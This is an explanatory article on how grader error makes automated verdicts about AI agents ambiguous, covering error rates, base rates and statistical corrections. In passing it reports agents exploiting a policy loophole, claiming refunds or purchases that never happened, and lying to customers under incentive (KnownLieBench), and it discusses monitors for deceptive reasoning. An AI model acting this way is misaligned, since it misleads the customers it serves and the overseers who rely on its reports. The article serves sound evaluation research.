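# The eval-the-evaluator problem: how grader error makes verdicts about AI agents ambiguous

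## What does an automated grader do when it reports a mismatch?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as search a database, edit files or book a flight. To find out how well an agent works, developers run it on many tasks and check the record of each run against a standard. A second language model often does the checking. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, calls such models autograders, though "LLM-as-a-judge" is the more common name. It describes them as a scalable alternative to human evaluation, with mixed reliability and possible systematic biases.

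Here, a grader is any program or model that reads the record of a run and returns a verdict. A mismatch is the verdict that the agent's behaviour did not match the task, policy, reference answer or stated intention. The eval-the-evaluator problem is that graders also make mistakes, so a mismatch may result from the agent's error or the grader's.

### One failed run

A customer with a basic economy ticket asks an airline's service agent to move her flight. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but it lets passengers change cabin and permits flight changes in the higher cabins. So the agent upgrades the ticket and then moves the flight. Under the grading rubric, the correct response was to refuse, so the grader marks the run as failed.

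Anthropic describes runs like this on τ2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the technical report that accompanied the model's release). Anthropic has given two answers to whether the agent failed. The system card treats the manoeuvre as a gap between the letter and the spirit of an instruction. Anthropic's later guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, mentions a loophole of this kind in a flight-booking task and credits the model with a better solution for the user.

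The choice of standard changed the scores considerably. On the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected several faults in the tasks and their grading, including the loopholes, Opus scored 87.8% and Sonnet scored 77.4%, so the gap grew from 0.1 to 10.4 points.

When a grader reports a mismatch on a booking change, at least four things may have happened:

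- The agent failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the plain case: an airline agent tells the customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, and the database holds no record of it.
- The grader misread the record. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk where a fixed script handles every case correctly, so any complaint about those runs is false by construction. A 14-billion-parameter grader that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 33 of 100 of them.
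- The reference or rubric was wrong. *SABER* (2025), which includes an audit of the earlier benchmark τ-bench, reports contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned airline set keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks. Some of the discarded answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling.
- The environment broke. In these benchmarks another language model plays the customer. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) documents a retail run in which the simulated customer never raised the retail problem at all and sent jailbreak attempts and writing requests instead, while the agent kept trying to return to authentication.

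The cabin-upgrade runs count as a rubric fault if the standard is the written policy, and as an agent failure if the standard is the airline's intent. The grader's accuracy is undefined until someone chooses between these standards.

### From task to score

Post-hoc evaluation means grading a run from its stored record after the run has ended. A run (many papers write "trial") is one attempt at a task, which has defined inputs and criteria for success. Each run leaves a transcript of messages, tool calls and results, and an outcome, which is the final state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, an agent closes with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

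A grader that reads only the transcript has to infer the outcome, and the agent's wording biases that inference. Advani tested five grader models with five prompts on τ2-bench transcripts. The graders scored runs 0.27 to 0.36 points higher on completion when the text contained words suggesting completion, whether or not the action had gone through.

The grader often receives less than the full transcript, such as a list of actions, the last screenshot, or another model's summary. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how the choice of input affects grading on 1,302 web-browsing runs that experts had labelled. A grader built on GPT-4o mini recognised 86.1% of the successful runs when given a text outline of the final page, and 73.9% when given neither the outline nor a screenshot.

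Mohammadi shows the extreme case. He copied correct runs from his support desk and injected one fault into each copy, such as a refund issued without the eligibility check. Many of these faults leave the final reply unchanged word for word, so a grader given only the request and the reply receives the same text for the faulty run and the clean one. It returned identical verdicts on all 151 such pairs. A better model would not help, because the grader's input contains no evidence of the fault.

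The prompt and the rubric then determine what the grader is asked and which categories it can use to answer. If the categories fit poorly, a fault the grader describes correctly can be scored as something else. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders over several turns. Its built-in grader scored three categories: intent, brand voice and personalization. In 114 rounds the grader's free-text notes described a fault in the order confirmation or the shopping cart, and in 113 of them the grader scored the fault under brand voice, the only category broad enough to include it. The pass/fail gate responded to crashes and hard assertions but did not use the rubric scores, and it failed none of the 220 rounds.

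A program then averages the verdicts into a score, usually the share of runs that passed. Agent failures, misreadings, bad answer keys and derailed customers all lower the score in the same way, and only someone who checks the records can tell them apart.

### Rules, models and people

A rule-based grader is ordinary code. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, multiply two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

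r = r_action × r_output

The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal state the task's author wrote. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. The conversation can take any course. This grading works only if each task has exactly one permissible outcome, so the designers tested the tasks on a GPT-4 agent (more than 40 times each in the retail set) and rewrote instructions until they saw no ambiguity. The later audits still found contradictions and ambiguities.

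Even a sound rule checks only what it encodes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that passing their check may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent can break the policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm and still get full marks. Rules also reject valid work. Anthropic reports that CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark, penalised the answer "96.12" because the key read "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other bugs and made the software around the agent less restrictive. In Lù and colleagues' web-browsing data, the benchmarks' official rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts judged successful.

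Developers use model-based graders where no exact check exists. A program can't check a refund conversation against a single correct version, or decide whether a research summary covers its question, because many different answers would be acceptable. The model reads the record and judges it against a written rubric. Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible and with models where necessary, and the web-browsing data suggest why. The best model-based grader there, built on GPT-4o, recognised 83.1% of the successful runs, far more than the rules did. But only 69.8% of the runs it passed were real successes, compared with 83.8% for the rules, so it passed roughly three times as many failed runs.

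Developers test the other two kinds of grader against reference labels from human graders. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another, which limits what any test against their labels can show.

### Two ways to be wrong

Cross the truth about a run with the grader's verdict and there are four cells:

| | Grader passes the run | Grader reports a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
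| Run met the standard | correct pass (1 − a) | false fail (a) |
| Run did not meet it | false pass (b) | correct mismatch (1 − b) |

The false-fail rate, a, is the share of truly successful runs that the grader marks as mismatches. The false-pass rate, b, is the share of truly failed runs that it accepts. Each row adds up to 1. The true success rate, θ, is the share of all runs that truly succeed (the top row). It describes the agent and the tasks, while a and b describe the grader. The probability that a given mismatch is the grader's error depends on all three numbers.

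One more quantity tells whether the verdicts carry any information:

J = 1 − a − b

Statisticians call J the Youden index, and a plainer name for it is "discrimination". It equals (1 − a) − b, the pass rate among good runs minus the pass rate among bad ones. A perfect grader has J = 1. At J = 0, a run has the same chance of passing whether it succeeded or failed, so the verdict provides no information about which happened.

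Papers report the same quantities as sensitivity and specificity, but the meaning of these terms depends on which outcome the paper treats as positive. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) count a correct response as positive, so sensitivity (also called recall) is 1 − a and specificity is 1 − b. Lù and colleagues also treat success as positive. Mohammadi counts the fault as positive, so his recall is 1 − b and his false-alarm rate is a. A recall of 0.99 can therefore mean that a grader almost never rejects good work or that it almost never misses bad work, depending on the paper. J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 under both conventions.

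Three of the graders that Mohammadi ran on 100 correct and 300 faulty support-desk runs show the range:

| Grader | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, sees request and reply | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 14B model, told to check each step | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 8B model, told to check each step | 1.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The 8-billion-parameter model flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall on faults was 99%, but it also flagged every correct run. It named the exact step where the fault lay in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so a reader who checked only a few of those 222 reports against the record would have come away impressed.

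J can also overstate how well a grader detects faults. The reply-only grader's J falls from 0.28 to 0.16 when Mohammadi compares each faulty run with the clean run he made it from. The pooled J is higher because several kinds of fault occurred mostly in refund cases, where this grader often reported mismatches even without a fault, and those reports counted as detections. The values of a and b are always averages over a particular mix of runs.

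### Calibrated, consistent, correct

The word "calibrated" has two meanings in this literature. Anthropic advises developers to calibrate model graders against human experts, with the aim of close agreement between their grades. Lee and colleagues quantify this by estimating a grader's two error rates from a calibration set, which consists of responses with both a human label and a grader verdict. Here, we call a grader calibrated if someone has estimated its error rates, a and b, this way on runs like those it now grades, even if the rates are high.

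The other meaning of calibration concerns stated probabilities. A grader that attaches a confidence to each verdict is calibrated in this sense if, for example, the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

A grader can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell faulty runs from sound ones. Three quarters of Mohammadi's runs contain a fault, so a grader that flagged every run at "75% sure" would have a calibration error of zero and a J of zero. His results show a similar pattern, in which the 8B grader that flagged nearly everything has a lower calibration error (0.148) than the reply-only grader (0.253), which discriminates a little.

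Consistency is a third property, and the easiest to measure, since grading the same runs twice and comparing the verdicts takes no human labels. It is a poor substitute for accuracy because a useless grader can be more consistent than a better one. A grader that marks every run as a failure agrees with itself 100% of the time, yet its J is 0. If a grader instead errs at random on one reading in five, for good and bad runs alike, two of its readings agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but its J is 0.6.

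Real graders show a milder version of this. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models on choosing the better of two answers, with each pair shown in both orders. An unbiased grader would pick the first position half the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had test–retest reliability above 0.95, yet their rates of picking the first position differed from 50% by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) states as a formal proposition that a grader's reliability and validity place no bound on each other.

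Agreement between different graders has the same weakness. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models from different companies graded legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. The models' scores were consistent with one another, but each model's scores correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the average score of three human annotators. The annotators may account for some of that gap, since they barely agreed among themselves on how comprehensive an analysis was.

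## What does a single mismatch verdict say about the agent?

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and truly succeeds on 900 of them, so θ = 90%. Its grader has a false-fail rate of a = 10% and a false-pass rate of b = 20%. The grader wrongly fails 90 of the 900 good runs. It correctly fails 80 of the 100 bad runs and passes the other 20. It therefore reports 170 mismatches, and in 90 of them (53%) the agent had succeeded.

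This grader classifies 890 of the 1,000 runs correctly, but a developer who picks one of its 170 mismatch verdicts at random and blames the agent will be wrong slightly more than half the time.

The general formula adds up the two sources of mismatches. Good runs make up a share θ of the total, and the grader fails a share a of them. Bad runs make up 1 − θ, and the grader fails 1 − b of them. The mismatch rate is therefore

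m = aθ + (1 − b)(1 − θ)

and the share of mismatches that are the grader's errors is

w = aθ / m

The second formula follows from Bayes' theorem. Lee and colleagues derive the equivalent expression for the pass rate, 1 − m, and use it to correct measured success rates, as the next section discusses.

Odds make the effect of one verdict easier to see. Among mismatches, the odds of a real failure against a grader error are

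(1 − θ)/θ × (1 − b)/a

The first factor is the odds that a run failed, before anyone has seen the verdict. The second is the number by which a failing verdict multiplies those odds. For the grader in the example it is 0.8/0.1 = 8, so odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, and the probability that the agent failed rises from 10% to 47%. The verdict is informative, but the agent is still more likely to have succeeded than failed, because failures were rare to begin with.

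The false-fail rate matters much more here than the rate of missed bad runs (b). If the grader caught every bad run (b = 0), 90 of 190 mismatches would still be wrong (47%). Halving the false-fail rate to 5% instead would leave 45 of 125 mismatches wrong (36%), and lowering it to 1% would leave 9 of 89 wrong (10%).

### The same grader on a better agent

Keep the grader fixed and change only the agent. For 1,000 runs:

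| True success rate | Mismatches | Real failures among them | Grader errors among them | Share that are grader errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 400 | 50 | 11% |
| 80% | 240 | 160 | 80 | 33% |
| 90% | 170 | 80 | 90 | 53% |
| 98% | 114 | 16 | 98 | 86% |

From the first row to the last, the number of mismatches falls by a factor of four, but the number of real failures among them falls by a factor of 25. The number of good runs wrongly marked as mismatches nearly doubles, because there are more good runs. A flawless agent would still get 100 mismatches, all of them wrong. With these error rates, most mismatches are grader errors once the agent succeeds on more than 89% of runs.

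Passing verdicts, by contrast, become more trustworthy as the success rate rises. At a success rate of 50%, 100 of the 550 passed runs are really failures (18%). At 98%, only 4 of 886 are (about 0.5%). If a developer keeps the same grader while the agents improve, its failing verdicts will become less trustworthy, so the grader will seem to have gotten worse even though it hasn't changed.

A grader's overall agreement with human raters doesn't show how often its failing verdicts are wrong. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a paper on legal question answering, compared a model-based grader with human raters and found that they agreed on 88.3% of answers. Its table of verdicts implies that the grader failed 15% of correct answers and passed 3% of incorrect ones, and that about 28% of its failing verdicts were wrong. The system under test answered 72% of the questions correctly. If the grader had the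 same error rates on a system that answered 95% correctly, about 75% of its failing verdicts would be wrong, while overall agreement would fall only to 86%.

These projections assume that a and b stay the same as agents improve, which is doubtful. A stronger agent's failures may be subtler and so easier for the grader to miss. If the false-pass rate rose to 50% for the 98% agent, only 10 of its 108 mismatches would be real failures. A better agent might instead leave clearer records, and if that cut the false-fail rate to 2%, the share of mismatches caused by grader error would drop from 86% to 55%. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) studies how grader error depends on the agent's version, using 35 coding agents on a benchmark where the software's own tests supply the reference labels.

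### Rare misconduct

Developers also use graders to look for behaviour that they expect in very few runs, such as deception. The arithmetic is the same, except that θ is now the share of runs without the misconduct. If 1 run in 100 is deceptive, then in 1,000 runs the same grader flags 8 of the 10 deceptive runs and 99 of the 990 honest ones, so 93% of its flags are false. If 1 run in 1,000 is deceptive, more than 99% are false. For half of the flags to be correct at that lower rate, the grader could flag no more than about 1 honest run in 1,250.

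*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 graders at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Each grader looks for one kind of fault, such as discriminatory framing or a truncated reply. The team ran all of them on 2,482 synthetic test cases, producing about 52,000 verdicts. The graders raised 4,002 flags, and the team judged 24 (0.6%) to be correct.

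The team then made the graders much harder to trigger. Many graders now had to fail a case on several readings, up to five, before it counted as a flag. The team also chose a suitable model for each fault and rewrote the rubrics so that only clear, material faults would fail. On the same cases, the graders now raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct. The other 45 imply a false-fail rate below 0.1%, yet they were about half of all flags.

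The before-and-after comparison is rough because the team checked the first set of flags partly with fixed rules and the second entirely by hand, and had tuned the graders on these same cases. But Rohlfs and colleagues' general conclusion follows from the arithmetic: when failures are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate produces far more false flags than there are real failures. One percent of 52,000 verdicts is about 520 false flags, against a few dozen real faults.

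Sometimes flags are wrong mainly because the grader flags too many runs, not because the problem is rare. Lù and colleagues had experts mark the web-browsing runs in which the agent took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects. The published percentages imply 72 such runs among 1,106, or 6.5%. A GPT-4o grader caught 91.7% of them, but only 7.7% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged more than three quarters of all the runs. A flag from this grader raised the probability that a run contained such actions from 6.5% to only 7.7%, and would be close to worthless at any base rate.

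Newer graders are somewhat better at detecting side effects. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on 292 runs from the same collection, 19 of which had side effects. The graders that write out an answer scored between 27% and 34% on F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of cases caught), compared with 14% for the GPT-4o grader on the larger set. All the graders tested in the 2026 paper scored 84% to 90% on detecting agents stuck in loops, so side effects seem to be hard to recognise as well as rare.

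Accusations of rare misconduct can also be mostly right. OpenAI used a monitor to check GPT-5-thinking's written reasoning for deception, according to figures from the GPT-5 system card relayed by the think tank AEI. OpenAI found deceptive reasoning in about 2.1% of the model's responses and put the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. If both figures hold at that rate of deception, the monitor wrongly flags only about 0.4% of honest responses.

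The "if" matters because precision depends on how common the behaviour was in the test. If OpenAI had measured the same 81% and 84% on a test set where half the responses were deceptive, the false accusation rate would be about 20%. In traffic with 2.1% deception, only 8% of that monitor's flags would be correct.

Measuring either rate requires examples that someone can label with confidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack such examples for strategic deception.

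### When nobody has measured the grader

A developer with an uncalibrated grader knows only m. Suppose that it is 17%, as in the running example. The equation for m then has three unknowns, and very different situations satisfy it:

| True success rate (θ) | False-fail rate (a) | False-pass rate (b) | Mismatch rate | Share that are grader errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
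| 100% | 17% | any | 17% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 20% | 17% | 53% |
| 50% | 0% | 66% | 17% | 0% |

The first row describes a perfect grader and an agent that fails 17% of the time. In the second, the agent never fails and every mismatch is a grader error. In the last, the agent fails half of its tasks and the grader misses two thirds of those failures. More runs would measure the 17% mismatch rate more precisely, but they would not show which of the four rows is correct.

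When a grader's error rates haven't been measured, we can't tell how likely it is that a mismatch verdict comes from the grader's error rather than the agent's. The probability could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If we assume the grader is "probably about 90% accurate", we can calculate an estimate, but it will be only as reliable as that assumption.

Verdicts remain ambiguous even when a second model checks them. Rohlfs and colleagues also examined six months of production data, in which 2.5 million evaluations produced 140,000 failing verdicts. A second model did not corroborate 94% of those verdicts. The first grader may have raised mostly false alarms, and the team's other evidence suggests it did. But a second grader that passes nearly everything would produce the same 94%, and its error rates are as unknown as the first grader's.

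A developer can put limits on the share of mismatches that are grader errors without knowing all three numbers. If the developer measures only the false-fail rate and finds it is 10%, then a mismatch rate of 17% implies that at most 54% of the mismatches are grader errors, whatever the other two numbers are. If the developer also assumes that the grader catches at least half of the real failures, the share must be between 49% and 54%. Grading a set of runs known to be good is therefore very informative, because it measures the false-fail rate.

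### How one study admitted its graders

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested its graders before relying on them. In its benchmark, KnownLieBench, a customer-service agent talks to a customer who is owed something the company would prefer not to provide, such as a refund to a card. Before each conversation, a neutral question checks whether the model knows what the customer is owed. Afterwards, a grader reads the dialogue and the facts of the case and reports whether the agent made a false claim.

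Two people independently labelled 60 items and settled their disagreements, and the researchers compared five candidate graders with the resulting labels. To pass, a grader needed a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.70 and a "false-positive rate" of at most 15% on each half of the set. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed. GPT-5.1 became the main grader, with a kappa of 0.815 over all 60 items and a false-positive figure of 9.3%.

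The study defines its 9.3% false-positive rate as the share of the grader's lie verdicts that the humans rejected. This is w, and it depends on how common lies were among the validation items. In most statistical writing, a false-positive rate is instead the share of honest items that the grader calls lies, which is a in the notation used here.

Lies were very common in the study. The published figures fit a set of 42 lies and 18 honest items, and imply that GPT-5.1 called about 24% of the honest items lies. On a set with 30% lies, the same error rates would give a "false-positive rate" of 36%, and GPT-5.1 would have failed the admission test. With 5% lies, the figure would be 82%. On the study's mix, a grader that never missed a lie could call 37% of the honest items lies and still pass both tests.

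The 24% estimate rests on only eighteen honest items, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to nearly 50%. The study's control condition, which has the same cases but no incentive to deny the customer anything, is a better check. There, GPT-5.1 reported lies in at most 2.1% of the dialogues for every model with published control results. That figure includes any false accusations, so GPT-5.1's false-fail rate on ordinary honest dialogues can't be much higher. The honest items in the validation set were probably harder to grade.

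The control also helps with individual models. GPT-5.1 reported lies in 2.08% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's control dialogues and in 52% to 54% of its dialogues under the incentive. Grader error at the control rate would explain almost none of that increase, although a truthful agent that pushes the company's preferred option hard may be more difficult to grade than one under no pressure. Claude Sonnet 5's rates were 1.64% in the control and 1.56% under the incentive, where it received one lie verdict at each of the three levels of customer trust that the study tested. Those rates could come from an agent that occasionally lies or a grader that occasionally errs.

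Both graders passed the admission test but still produced different lie rates. When the researchers regraded stored dialogues from three open-weight models, the rates from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 differed by 6.8 percentage points on average, and by as much as 16 points. Part of the average gap came from malformed outputs by Claude Haiku 4.5, which the software counted as "no lie".

### Verdicts that a reader can check

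The argument so far assumes that a grader outputs only "fail" for a mismatch. Many graders also output reasons, and some of these are easy to verify. If the reason is that an agent promised a $686 refund and never issued it, anyone with access to the database can check whether the refund was issued. After that check, the grader's error rates no longer matter for this run. So not every mismatch from an uncalibrated grader is ambiguous.

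The same goes for mismatches from exact rules, and checking these often shows that the agent was right. In an example from Lù and colleagues, the rule requires the bare name "Acadia National Park" and fails an agent that gives it in a full sentence. A reader who compares the two strings can see at once that the answer was right. Even when readers know exactly what a rule compared, they still have to decide whether it was the right comparison.

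How far people can check a grader's verdicts depends on the kind of fault and the number of flags. After the changes at MagicSchool, the graders flagged 14 replies as truncated and 16 as malformed, and manual inspection confirmed all 30. They also flagged 20 replies as incomplete, all wrongly. Anyone can see that a reply breaks off mid-sentence, but whether it is complete depends on how one reads the request. The team could read 88 flags one by one, but it first applied fixed rules to the earlier 4,002, for instance to overrule flags whose stated reasoning contradicted the verdict.

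When there are too many mismatches to read, checking a random sample estimates w directly, without a, b or θ. The estimate applies only to that agent on those tasks, and it doesn't cover the failures that the grader passed (20 of the 100 in the running example).

The evidence has to come from the record of the run, since a grader's explanation can describe events that never happened. In another case from Lù and colleagues, the user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent stopped after putting it in the cart. The grader passed the run and wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal. A grader can also fail a run based on an invented event.

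KnownLieBench guards against this with software that counts a lie only if the grader supplies a quotation that matches something the agent wrote. A match proves that the agent made the statement, and a reader can check whether it was false by comparing it with the policy and the customer's file.

Whether the agent *lied* is harder to settle. The neutral question at the start shows that the model knew what the customer was owed, but it doesn't cover other claims, such as an invented fee or deadline, which could be honest mistakes. Across the fifteen models with stored dialogues, the agent mentioned the owed option at some point in 33% of the incentive dialogues that counted as lies. Counting only the dialogues where it never did lowers the lie rate from 21.9% to 14.7%.

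Some mismatches stay unresolved even after a careful reading. The record may lack the deciding fact. For example, it may contain only the agent's final reply when the alleged fault is a skipped eligibility check. People may also agree on what happened but disagree about the standard, as with the airline agent that upgraded a ticket in order to move the flight. A reader who can't settle a case, or hasn't tried, can still estimate the probability that the agent failed, but only if the grader is calibrated and there is an estimate of how often such agents fail. That probability is an average over mismatches from similar runs, so the 47% in the running example may be far too high for an easy task or far too low for a hard one.

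## How does grader error change a measured success rate, and how is it corrected?

A success rate averages over many verdicts, so one might hope that the grader's errors cancel out. They do so at only one success rate. The pass rate p counts the good runs that the grader accepts and the failed runs that it misses:

p = (1 − a)θ + b(1 − θ) = b + Jθ

For the grader in the running example (a = 10%, b = 20%, J = 0.7), this gives:

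| True success rate | Pass rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | +14 |
| 50% | 55% | +5 |
| 67% | 67% | 0 |
| 80% | 76% | −4 |
| 90% | 83% | −7 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

Grader error raises a weak agent's score, because the grader can wrongly pass its many failed runs, and lowers a strong agent's score, because the grader can wrongly fail its many good ones. The errors balance when aθ = b(1 − θ), or θ = b/(a + b), which is two thirds here. Lee and colleagues show the same pattern for a more lenient grader (a = 10%, b = 30%), whose errors balance at 75%.

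The pass rate also understates differences between agents. Two agents whose true success rates differ by 10 points differ by only 7 in pass rate, because J multiplies the gap. And since a perfect agent would score 90%, a developer might mistake reaching that maximum for stalled progress.

Extra runs don't correct any of this. With 1,000 runs, the usual 95% interval (a range built so that 95% of such ranges contain the true value) is 83% ± 2.3 points, well below the true rate of 90%. With 100,000 runs, the interval would shrink to ± 0.2 points but would still be centered on 83%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of the lenient grader, these intervals almost never contained the true rate, except when the true rate was close to the crossing point.

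### Undoing the error

If a and b are known, the equation for the pass rate can be solved for θ:

θ = (p − b) / (1 − a − b)

In the running example, (0.83 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.90. Subtracting 0.20 removes the pass rate an agent would get if it failed every task, and dividing by 0.70 restores the scale to run from 0 to 1. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

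Lee and colleagues apply the formula to model-based graders. A developer gets p from the test runs, estimates a and b by running the same grader with the same prompt on the calibration set, and puts all three into the formula. The method treats the human labels as correct, so any mistakes in them carry over into a and b.

The formula also provides a rough check on the error rates. A grader's expected pass rate must lie between b and 1 − a, whatever the agent's true success rate. If the grader in the example passed 93% of the runs, the corrected success rate would be 104%. A small overshoot like this can be sampling noise, but a large one means the error rates from the calibration set don't hold for the test runs.

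A similar correction works for graders that give scores on a scale. A table with the probability of each score for each true category replaces the two error rates, and instead of dividing by J, the correction inverts the table as a matrix. Lee and colleagues simulated reviews of 1,000 papers by a grader that avoids extreme scores. The grader rated about 312 papers "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction lowered the estimate to about 265. A larger table needs more labels because each category has its own error rates to estimate.

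### How precise is the corrected rate?

The corrected rate depends on three estimates (p, a and b), and each adds uncertainty. With n test runs, n_good labelled successes and n_bad labelled failures, the variance is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + θ² a(1 − a)/n_good + (1 − θ)² b(1 − b)/n_bad ] / J²

With 1,000 test runs and 100 labelled runs of each class, the three terms in the brackets are 0.000141, 0.000729 and 0.000016. Dividing their sum by J² (0.49) and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.3 points, so the 95% interval is 90% ± 8.3 points. This interval contains the true rate but is more than three times as wide as the misleading one around 83%.

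Most of that width comes from the calibration set. With unlimited test runs, the first term would disappear, but the interval would still be ± 7.6 points. Only more labels would reduce the rest, and halving it to ± 3.8 would take four times as many.

The simple formula can be unreliable when the calibration set is small. Lee and colleagues therefore add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, shift the interval's centre slightly, and cut it off at 0 and 100%. In the running example, this gives an interval of about 83% to 100%. They also tested the method on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous chatbots' answers. With a tenth of the votes as calibration data, the intervals for six chatbots contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

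A developer can get somewhat more from the same labels by dividing them unevenly. In the example, 82% of the variance comes from the estimate of a, because 90% of the runs are good and so a affects far more verdicts than b does. Lee and colleagues' procedure begins with a small pilot, such as ten labelled runs of each class, to estimate the ratio b/a. It then divides the remaining labels so that

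n_bad / n_good ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(b/a)

For the running example, this means about 155 good runs and 45 bad ones, which narrows the interval from ± 8.3 to ± 7.1 points. The rule assumes a nearly perfect grader. The best split for this grader, about 174 to 26, would give ± 7.0.

### Graders that barely discriminate

The correction divides by J, so the corrected rate becomes less certain as J approaches zero. The reply-only grader from Mohammadi's support desk had a = 0.33, b = 0.39 and J = 0.28. If it graded 1,000 runs of an agent with a 90% success rate, and its error rates were estimated from 100 labelled runs of each class, the corrected interval would be about ± 32 percentage points. At J = 0, every agent gets the same pass rate, b, so the true success rate can't be recovered from it.

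A small J also magnifies mistakes in the estimated error rates. If the calibration set's estimate of a is 2 points too high, the corrected score of the 90% agent is 2.6 points too high with the grader from the running example and 7 points too high with the reply-only grader.

J is sometimes low in practice. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models grade answers to multiple-choice exam questions. When Mistral Large graded Gemma 3 12B's answers, J was about 0.40 on mathematics questions but 0.09 on biology questions, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The biology interval includes zero, so those verdicts may have carried no information about which answers were correct. Fiedler recommends reporting J with its interval before trusting a corrected score, and being more cautious about estimates from any method when J is low.

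The corrected rate can be further from the truth than the raw one. Fiedler cites earlier work in epidemiology that found this for medical tests, and it also happens in the running example near the crossing point. For an agent with a true success rate of 70%, the raw pass rate is 69%, with a typical error (root mean square) of 1.8 points. The corrected rate has almost no systematic bias, but its typical error is 4.0 points. At a true rate of 90%, the typical error is 7.1 points for the raw rate and 4.3 for the corrected rate. The corrected interval still represents the uncertainty better in both cases, because nobody can know that an agent is near the crossing point without some idea of a and b.

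### When human labels alone do better

The calibration set in the example contains 200 labelled runs. If people had instead labelled 200 random runs of the agent under test and counted the successes, the result would be 90% ± 4.2 points. That is more precise than the grader's corrected estimate, which has a margin of ± 7.6 points even with unlimited graded runs.

Lee and colleagues work out when the grader helps. With unlimited graded runs and calibration labels in the same mix as the test runs, the corrected estimate beats the same number of human labels if

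[ θa(1 − a) + (1 − θ)b(1 − b) ] / J² < θ(1 − θ)

In the running example, the left side is 0.198, more than twice the right side's 0.090, so the correction does worse than counting successes. If both error rates are equal, they must be below 14.6% for the correction to do better at a success rate of 50%, where the condition is easiest to meet, and below about 7% at a success rate of 90%. Counting successes is already quite precise for a very good or very bad agent, because nearly all of its runs come out the same way.

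None of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of simpler instructions, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it. So whether a grader saves labels depends on the task as well as the model.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with eight models that graded one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The correction needed fewer human labels than direct labelling in only 6 of the 56 pairs of grader and graded model. In the best case, GPT-5.5 grading Llama-3.1-8B, it needed about 31% fewer. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the grader would have required four times as many labels as direct labelling. On MMMU-Pro, where the questions include images,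 the correction saved no labels for any pair.

These figures favour the grader because they leave out the labelling needed to find enough runs of each class. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, finding 100 failed runs requires labelling about 1,000 random ones, and those labels alone would give the success rate to within ± 1.9 points. Looking for failures only among the grader's mismatches would take far fewer labels (about 213 in the running example), but the estimate of b, the false-pass rate, would then be zero because every failure found that way is one the grader caught.

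### Auditing the runs themselves

These comparisons all concern the Rogan–Gladen correction. Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), gets more information from the human labels. The grader marks every run, and people label a random sample of those runs. The difference between the two sets of verdicts in the sample is then used to correct the grader's average for the rest. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare PPI with Rogan–Gladen and derive variance formulas for both.

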